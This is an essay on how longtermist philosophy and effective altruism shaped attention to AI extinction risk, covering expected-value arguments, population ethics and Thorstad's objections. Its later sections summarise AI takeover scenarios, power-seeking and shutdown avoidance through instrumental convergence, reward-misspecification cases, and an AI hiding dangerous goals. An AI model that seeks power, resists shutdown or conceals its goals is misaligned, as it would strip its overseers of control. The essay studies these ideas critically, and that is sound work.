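# How longtermist philosophy shaped public attention to AI risk

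## Longtermism, effective altruism and existential risk: what the words mean

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be among our main moral priorities today. The word dates from 2017, but the ideas are older. From the early 2000s, philosophers who held them argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off. Donors, researchers and campaigners took up the argument, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. By 2023, newspapers and heads of government were discussing whether AI could cause human extinction. People disagree about how far the philosophers brought this about, and the dispute is hard to follow because people on every side use "longtermist", "effective altruist" and "person worried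 about AI" interchangeably.

### Longtermism and strong longtermism

In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) distinguish longtermism from ordinary appeals to think ahead. People who want a government to take the long view on climate or poverty usually mean decades, perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously the idea that the right choice today may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. They treat the far future as a priority, though not necessarily the only one.

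Strong longtermists go further and hold that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from now. They consider decisions such as how a society should spend unrestricted money or which career a person should choose. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their benchmark for near-future good is distributing antimalarial bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000 on average. They argue that the available benefits to the far future are many times larger, judged by what we can know when we choose, though they do not call the benefit of bednets small.

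If longtermists are right, less may have to change than critics fear. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard argument supports only a "minimal" conclusion, that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more resources into a few dangers from technology, including AI. Less than 2% of world output might be enough. On the "expansive" version, the far future would determine nearly every decision that nearly anyone faces, even after more than half of world output had gone to it. Greaves and Tarsney consider the case for that version much more speculative. The objection to sacrificing the present generation therefore counts heavily against expansive longtermism but hardly at all against a request for more research on AI safety.

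### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but it wouldn't meet the definition because humanity could recover. The definition covers extinction and also some futures in which everybody survives. For example, if human life continued but could never develop into some "posthuman" form, Bostrom counted that as an existential disaster, which he called a "crunch". Many later writers kept his definition but dropped the idea that fulfilling humanity's potential requires becoming posthuman.

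AI was on the list of existential risks from the start. Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might unknowingly be living. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person.

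The term "existential risk" refers to a kind of event and doesn't imply any theory of why that event would be bad. A person can use it without caring about the distant future.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is broader than either of these ideas. In *Effective Altruism*, Pummer and MacAskill (2019) describe it as an intellectual and practical project of working out how to do the most good and trying to do it. Effective altruists count everyone's wellbeing equally, whatever their nationality, race or gender. They also try to be neutral between causes, so a donor whose mother died of a rare cancer would not fund research on that cancer for that reason alone. Pummer and MacAskill insist that the project is neither a moral theory nor a disguised form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. They expect effective altruists to disagree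 about whether impartiality extends to people who may never exist, and about how much weight those people should get.

### Where the terms come apart

A person can fear an existential risk without being a longtermist. For example, a 40-year-old nurse might think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. She might want governments to act because she, her children and some eight billion other people would die, while having no opinion about distant generations.

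The economist Tyler Cowen comes close to the reverse case. He has argued that faster economic growth is one of the best things we can do for people in the far future, a longtermist sort of reason. Yet he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", according to an interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen* on The Book Haven, a Stanford books blog. The episode description he posted on his own site, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), adds the political complaint that people worried about AI are too ready to empower the state against a danger that is far from certain. These views are consistent, whether or not he would accept the longtermist label, because a longtermist also needs a factual belief about machines before concluding that AI is the thing to work on.

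An effective altruist need not be a longtermist. A donor might compare charities, follow the evidence and give a tenth of her income to bednets, and nothing to other causes, because bednets seem to do the most good. She is an effective altruist by any reasonable definition, but she may doubt that anyone can predictably improve the far future, or she may reject longtermist ethics. Even Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis became a founding text of longtermism, accepted that priorities depend on ethical assumptions. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the thesis, he made existential risk the top global priority on his own assumptions, but wrote that causes such as health in the developing world become more pressing if those assumptions are significantly relaxed.

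### Expected value and the worth of extra lives

Those assumptions concern how to treat uncertainty and how to value people who do not yet exist.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, and another has one chance in a thousand of saving 50,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the second is 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 lives, so someone who goes by expected value picks it even though it will almost certainly fail. Arguments for reducing existential risk often take this form, with far larger estimates of the lives at stake.

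On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives is good. Take a family of three, each with a wellbeing of 70, for a total of 210. The parents have a second child whose wellbeing is 60, and nobody else's life changes. The total is now 270, so on this view the world has improved by 60.

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. Treating the first child's asthma therefore improves the world, because an existing person gains, but having the second child does not, because nobody would have missed out if that child had never been born. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, takes this view of a couple's possible third child, holding that, other things equal, the world is exactly as good with the child as without and the couple are free to choose. Many people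 qualify the view with what Mogensen, in *What does the future ask of us?*, calls the axiological asymmetry. On this qualified view, an extra happy life makes things neither better nor worse, but an extra life that is not worth living makes them worse.

Extinction would be a catastrophe on both views, since everyone alive would die. On the total view, the loss also includes every happy life that would have followed, and counting those lives produces the very large numbers.

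### From Parfit to the word "longtermism"

The modern discussion starts in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a book about personal identity and the foundations of ethics. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of history ahead of them.

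Parfit made this argument even though he rejected the total view. He could not accept what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He expected agreement about extinction both from utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and from people who care little about sums of happiness but would mourn the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

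Survey evidence supports his guess about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to make the comparison, with 80% deaths instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% judged the difference between near-extinction and extinction to be the greater one. In an American sample, the figure was 19%.

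Bostrom's 2002 paper turned Parfit's comparison into a field of study, with a definition, a classification and a list of threats. He explained in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that he had first presented the material to technological futurists at a gathering of the institute, a group concerned with nanotechnology.

Effective altruism grew out of efforts to fight poverty. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. Giving What We Can's *Our history* traces Ord's decision to the ethicist Peter Singer, who had long argued that the rich should give much more to the poor. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million. REF's *Giving What We Can*, a case study for Britain's official assessment of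 university research, describes the organisation as dedicated to fighting poverty in the developing world, but also lists the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, among its supporters. The wider effective altruism movement followed in 2011.

Beckstead's career shows how the two concerns met. In May 2013 he submitted his thesis at Rutgers University, Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argued that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. By then he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he had just joined Bostrom's institute. These details come from Muehlhauser (2013), *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. Luke Muehlhauser conducted the interview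 for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he ran and which worked on the dangers of AI.

People with these views still had no good name for them and used phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction". MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, and first defined it as a version of what is now called strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" alone for the milder claim, which is the definition at the head of this section. He did so partly because he expected the public to find that claim attractive and to push back against the stronger one.

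### The separate root of AI worry

People worried about intelligent machines long before longtermism, and two of the early arguments did not depend on a theory about the value of future generations. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could so far surpass us. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

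Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, brought this line of thought to the internet. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, but later came to believe that it would be lethal by default. A community formed around his essays and, from 2009, the website LessWrong. Its members call themselves rationalists and try to correct errors in their own reasoning. *Thinking About AI*, a post on the technology investor's blog Continuations, credits Yudkowsky with two decades of blogging about the danger.

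The rationalists mainly asked whether a superhuman machine would do what its makers wanted, while the longtermists asked how much it would matter if humanity died out. Because a person can answer either question and ignore the other, the distinction matters when judging longtermism's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a minister becomes alarmed about AI after reading Yudkowsky, longtermist philosophy may have played no part, or it may have contributed if longtermist donors helped to spread his ideas.

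The evidence will rarely separate the two histories clearly, because Bostrom belongs to both and the two communities were interviewing each other by 2013. In a December 2022 talk quoted by New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), Cowen called it an interesting historical and sociological question why fear of AI had become intertwined with giving to fight malaria. The ideas did not logically require this connection, and a small number of people in Oxford and California had a lot to do with it.

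### Three measures of public attention

"Public attention" is as slippery as "longtermist", and it helps to split it into things that someone can count.

Media salience is how prominent the issue is in the news. Researchers can measure it by the number of articles that mention extinction from AI, or by the share of all AI coverage that does. Either measure can be high even if many of the articles mock the idea.

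Concern is what people report when a pollster asks how worried they are. It is easy to overrate, because respondents can agree that extinction is alarming without giving anything up. Asking what they would prioritize is a better test. In one experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Americans stated how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the highest priority. Some had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make them set a lower threshold for extinction. Lowering this threshold did not change how they ranked preventing extinction against other priorities.

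Hearings, bills, budgets, summits and new public bodies show that a subject is on the government agenda. The government agenda can run well ahead of the other two, since a few advisers can bring a subject to a minister when hardly any voter has heard of it. It can also lag far behind them, as when polls show widespread worry but the legislature passes nothing.

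## From the size of the future to the priority of AI risk

The longtermist case for working on AI is an argument about where the next dollar, or the next career, does the most good. It has five premises:

1. The future may contain vastly more people than are alive today.
2. Those people's lives count as much as ours.
3. Some things we can do now change the odds between outcomes that would last for a very long time.
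4. Shaping the development of advanced AI is one of those things.
5. The world spends very little on it, so extra money still goes a long way.

Anyone who accepts all five and ranks options by expected value will probably conclude that money for AI safety does far more good than money for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill quantified the argument in 2021, which makes it easier to see which objections would change the conclusion and which would only weaken it.

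### How many lives

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Each star might power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore run about 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and all the stars together about 10³⁸. Counting one such population per century, he calculated a loss of roughly 10²⁹ potential lives for every second of delay.

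For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he offered a lower figure. If ten billion biological humans can live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³ people, and we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay. He thought the exact numbers mattered less than their enormous size, and concluded that ensuring that we settle space at all matters far more than settling it soon.

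Greaves and MacAskill start with humanity's future on Earth. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for about another billion. Ten billion lives per century for a million years comes to 100 trillion lives, or 10¹⁴. They then point out that optimistic possibilities change this expected number much more than pessimistic ones. A 50% chance of having no future at all only halves it, while a 1% chance of a much bigger future, with a trillion people per century for 100 million years, multiplies it by about 100.

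Scenarios with very large populations dominate the expected number of future lives even if they are unlikely. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses figures from Toby Newberry, who estimated 10²⁷ future lives if biological humans fill the solar system, 10³⁶ if they spread across the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if the inhabitants of the Milky Way are digital. A 0.01% chance of the 10³⁶ scenario adds 10³² expected lives, whatever probabilities one gives the other scenarios.

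Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the expected number of future lives. Their main one is 10²⁴, which they regard as the least that any reasonable person should accept. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system and no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and digital minds never exist. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, derives 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1% chance that humanity continues at ten billion people per century until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

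The main estimate depends almost entirely on the chances of outcomes like settling the galaxy, and nobody has much evidence about those chances. The restricted estimate does not depend on assumptions about space travel or digital minds, so it is the fairer test of the argument.

### Outcomes that last

These numbers are useful to a donor only if she can affect the people they count, and the effects of most of what we do fade. Greaves and MacAskill call the general version of this worry the washing-out hypothesis. It holds that the expected difference between our options shrinks so quickly with time that the best option usually depends on near-term effects. They accept this for many choices.

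Their exception depends on what they call a persistent state, a condition that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. If the world could soon settle into one of several persistent states, some much better than others, and something we do now shifts the probabilities, the effects of what we do will last as long as the state does.

Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humans are extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. Human survival is also a persistent state if the estimates above are even roughly right. Even on the restricted estimate, lowering the risk of near-term extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

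Preventing extinction does not automatically take priority over preventing smaller disasters, however. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden examine this question in a chapter that Alexandrie outlined in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). Suppose a catastrophe kills 10% of the world's population. If the population later recovers, less than 10% of all future lives are lost, so extinction would eliminate more than ten times as many, much as Parfit thought. If the population never recovers and every later generation is 10% smaller, extinction would eliminate exactly ten times as many, in proportion to the immediate deaths. Alexandrie and Eden find that standard population models do not guarantee a recovery. A donor who cares about the far future might then have as much reason to prevent large disasters as to prevent total ones.

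AI could produce persistent states with or without extinction, and Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this might happen. In a takeover, an AI becomes superintelligent through the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, gathers resources and removes whatever threatens its survival. It then kills people or suppresses them permanently. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian leader gets superintelligent AI first and uses it to dominate the world, with an AI police force to find rebels and an AI army to prevent a coup. Before dying, he hands power to an AI built to share his goals. Software can copy itself and doesn't age, so either regime might last as long as civilization does.

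### A hundred dollars for AI safety

The calculation itself is short. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The spending therefore lowers the risk by

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

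A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplying that reduction by the expected number of future lives gives the equivalent of a trillion lives saved per $100 on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. The same $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives, at roughly $4,000 a life.

They did the same for two other dangers. The table shows the expected lives saved, or the equivalent, for every $100.

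| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Of the three risks, only AI beats bednets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and NASA's budget shows what it costs to find them. The pandemic figure uses published risk estimates and a World Bank estimate of what better health systems would cost. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence to guide cost-effectiveness estimates".

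Greaves and MacAskill cite some evidence for the 0.1%. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave the same median for AI. Greaves and MacAskill chose a figure fifty times lower to be cautious. As they note, people who attend conferences on catastrophe are presumably more worried than most, though this applies less to the AI researchers. The 1% is their own estimate. They cite no study for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could have studied the question in 2021.

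On the restricted estimate, and keeping the 0.1% risk, $1 billion for AI safety would still match bednets if it prevented only one in 400,000 of the catastrophes instead of the assumed one in 100. But several inputs could be wrong at once. Greaves and MacAskill work out a case in which the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. AI safety then saves only 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets do. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit that the point is contentious.

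The argument assumes that few people are working on the problem, a premise usually called neglectedness. This premise is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the multiplication, but it explains why $1 billion might achieve so much. Well-informed donors fund the best opportunities first, so the first billion should do more good than the hundredth. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, only one large foundation, Open Philanthropy, had made AI risk a main focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. They consider the premise crucial, and they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Of the five premises, only this one would be undermined by the argument's success, because each donor it persuades makes the problem a little less neglected.

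### Whether future lives count as much

Many economists discount future benefits simply because they come later. Even a small discount of this kind defeats the argument, because at 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for about one 20,000th of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill use a rate of zero and say that nearly all moral philosophers agree with them. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% endorsed a zero rate.

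Person-affecting views are a more serious obstacle. On these views, extinction is bad only for the people it kills, so the 10²⁴ future lives don't count. The deaths it causes may well be reason enough to act, but they aren't a longtermist reason.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population, but they argue that the case for AI safety doesn't, because many AI disasters would leave a huge population alive. If a dictator's AI successor rules trillions of people for millions of years, those people exist whether their lives are good or wretched, and making their lives better is an improvement on almost any moral view. By the same reasoning, pessimists who expect the future to contain more misery than happiness should want to prevent a permanent tyranny, even if they might not mind extinction.

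This reply seems right as far as it goes. Some "narrow" person-affecting views escape it because they treat futures with different people in them as impossible to compare, and almost anything we do about AI will change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible for that reason. The larger difficulty is that their 0.1% covers every sort of AI catastrophe, including one in which a machine kills everybody and then fills the galaxy with factories that feel nothing. A person-affecting donor would treat that outcome as equivalent to extinction. She needs the probability of a populated and terrible future, which they don't estimate separately. The reply gives her a longtermist reason to care about AI, but she cannot simply adopt their figure of a trillion lives per $100.

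### Cluelessness

In one sense, we clearly have no idea what our actions will do to the distant future. If you go shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, you slightly delay some strangers, which changes who meets whom and eventually who is born, and one of those people may turn out to be a tyrant. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out when we decide what to do, because we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from shopping on Tuesday than from shopping on Wednesday.

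They argue that spending on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect. The spending may fail, but they think it is too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to make AI more dangerous as safer.

Some work on existential risk could well do harm, though. The philosopher David Thorstad, a co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, gives an example in *High risk, low reward*. Several people who worry about extinction, including Ord, oppose developing better technology for deflecting asteroids, because miners and armies would use it too and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. A well-meaning donor could have funded this research, and a simple estimate of its benefits would have supported the decision.

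Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. The benefits of science would not have occurred to them. We may be missing something just as large. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a sensible decision-maker can include a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and still act on what she knows. This fairly describes how to act rationally with limited knowledge, but it gives less reassurance that the action will help, which I suspect is what worries most people who raise the medieval example.

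Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is this thin, no single probability is justified. They think a careful person should consider a range of probabilities and call one option better only if it is better under every probability in that range. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would produce an estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100 for AI safety, but they are less confident of this than of their claims about single probabilities.

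People also tend to dislike unknown odds. Most would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and donating to bednets is more like betting on the first urn. Greaves and MacAskill regard this preference as irrational. They add that, in any case, an altruist should mind uncertainty about how the world will go, not about her own contribution. The world's future is already very uncertain, and funding AI safety need not make it more uncertain.

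### Tiny probabilities

A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸) people has a thousand times the expected value of saving a thousand people for certain. But anyone who takes that gamble will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles, however small the probability, "fanaticism". Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

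Refusing the gamble also looks unreasonable. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas consider a long series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. At each step, the chance of winning falls very slightly and the prize becomes much larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a minute chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who prefers the start to the end must refuse at least one step, turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a trivial drop in the odds.

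The probabilities in the AI case may not be small enough for the worry about fanaticism to apply. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks that fanatical. On the figures above, the chance that $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe is ten times higher. An individual donor's chance is much lower. A $10,000 donation would pay for 1/100,000 of the programme, so it would have about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry is stronger here, though they are inclined to trust the calculation over our intuitions about very small probabilities.

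The seat-belt comparison addresses only the chance that the money works. The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives also relies on small chances of settling space, which a donor who ignores remote possibilities should ignore too. She can still use the restricted estimate, on which AI safety saves 100 lives per $100. The objection therefore rules out the figures in the trillions but doesn't change the ranking on these inputs.

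Even then, the calculation would show only that one option is better, and many people think we are often free to choose the lesser good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we have less of this freedom when the stakes are very high, the personal cost is fairly small and the better option violates nobody's rights. Redirecting money that someone already intended to give away meets these conditions. They deny that the argument could justify atrocities, partly because the prohibitions against them are much harder to outweigh, and partly because there is nearly always a way to achieve a similar long-term benefit without committing one.

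### If the danger never passes

In his main objection in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants almost all of the argument so far, including the use of expected value and the total view. He asks what happens if the future is as dangerous as the present.

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. We have a probability of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one as well, and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance of reaching its end, gives an expected value for the future of

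*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of everything after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together make *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore

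*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out. If *r* is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises our chance of survival by two percentage points and preserves a future worth 5*v*, for a gain of 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2%, the same cut raises our chance by only 0.2 points but preserves a future worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, the cut prevents more danger now, but the future it preserves is worth proportionally less. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life.

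Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures show how much depends on this. If there are ten billion lives per century and a total extinction risk of 20% in every century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, compared with 100 trillion in the restricted estimate. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk by one in 100,000 would then save 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is still twice as good as bednets, but a factor of two means little because one of the inputs is a guess.

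Thorstad tries several changes to the model that could make reducing risk more valuable. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. The benefit becomes very large only when the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2%, the cut is worth nearly 50,000*v*. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, starting from 20%, is worth only about 0.56*v*.

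Thorstad's model is awkward for the many longtermists who argue from high estimates of existential risk. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the model, such estimates do not strengthen the case for cutting the risk by a given proportion, and they weaken it in versions where each century is more valuable than the last.

The model does assume that value arrives at a steady or predictable pace. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on an effective altruist forum, disputes this, arguing that very advanced technology might create immense wellbeing in a short time. Even if humanity were doomed in the long run, it could then still gain enormously by surviving the next few centuries.

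### A dangerous period

Most longtermists who think the present is very dangerous don't expect the danger to last forever. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls and a very long future becomes possible.

Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk falls to 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century in either case, because we would almost certainly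 die out before reaching safety. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of dying each day. He argues that someone who faces it for only a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while someone who faces it for a year should probably try to enjoy the time left.

He then examines three reasons to expect safety soon and finds each too weak:

- Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. Greater international unity, for instance, would make leaders care about all of humanity, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so unity could make extinction at most about twenty times more important to their governments.
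- Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas people worried about AI and engineered diseases think it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally.
- Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord, however, puts all natural risks over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would hardly be stopped by a few colonists on Mars.

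This list leaves out the possibility that matters most for the priority of AI risk. AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example if a well-designed system became powerful enough to manage every other threat. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated for one paper. He made the same limit explicit in an earlier version, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where he judged only the arguments "which do not appeal to AI" to be too weak.

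*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum post, also discusses this. Its author distinguishes recurring dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from a transition we go through once. If superintelligent AI proves impossible, or if we build it and survive, much of the danger from AI is over, so a model that repeats that danger every century exaggerates the chance of extinction. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other dangers permanently. The author gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival and, when challenged, calls this a subjective judgement.

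The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that even a much smaller chance would be enough. In *x risk agnosticism*, he grants that risk might stay constant but denies that we can be anywhere near certain of it, so we should divide our confidence between futures where risk stays constant and futures where it falls. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he adds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad has replied that claims as strong as a coming age of safety need extensive argument, and that assigning them a probability of 1% does not remove that need.

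Chappell is right that an average over several possible futures can be large because of one improbable future. But a 1% chance of a safer future adds a lot only if that future is extremely safe. A 1% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a thousand per century adds only 0.16*v* to the value of Thorstad's 10% cut. If the risk instead falls to one in a million, the same chance adds about 160*v*. Longtermists therefore need some confidence that the future will be extraordinarily safe. The AI transition happens only once, which gives them a better reason for that confidence than wisdom, wealth or space travel does.

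### Would AI seek power?

The dispute so far assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad challenges that premise too, examining a widely used argument set out by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and humanity will eventually lose all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

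The step about seeking power usually rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will find certain things useful, such as money, information and continuing to exist. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument about AI depends on a far stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

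Some support for the stronger claim comes from machines that learned the wrong goal. When researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes are typical of very simple systems and less likely in language models, which understand much about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

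That conversation is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do with real power, because it only shows what a chatbot says about an imaginary case. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, keeping more options open is at least as good as giving them up under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. An agent that is switched off has no options left, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad first replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He then imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough,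 the same theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. This would mean either that the danger is absurdly easy to solve or that counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour.

The theorem also works by shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His upbringing helped shape his values, just as training will help shape an AI system's.

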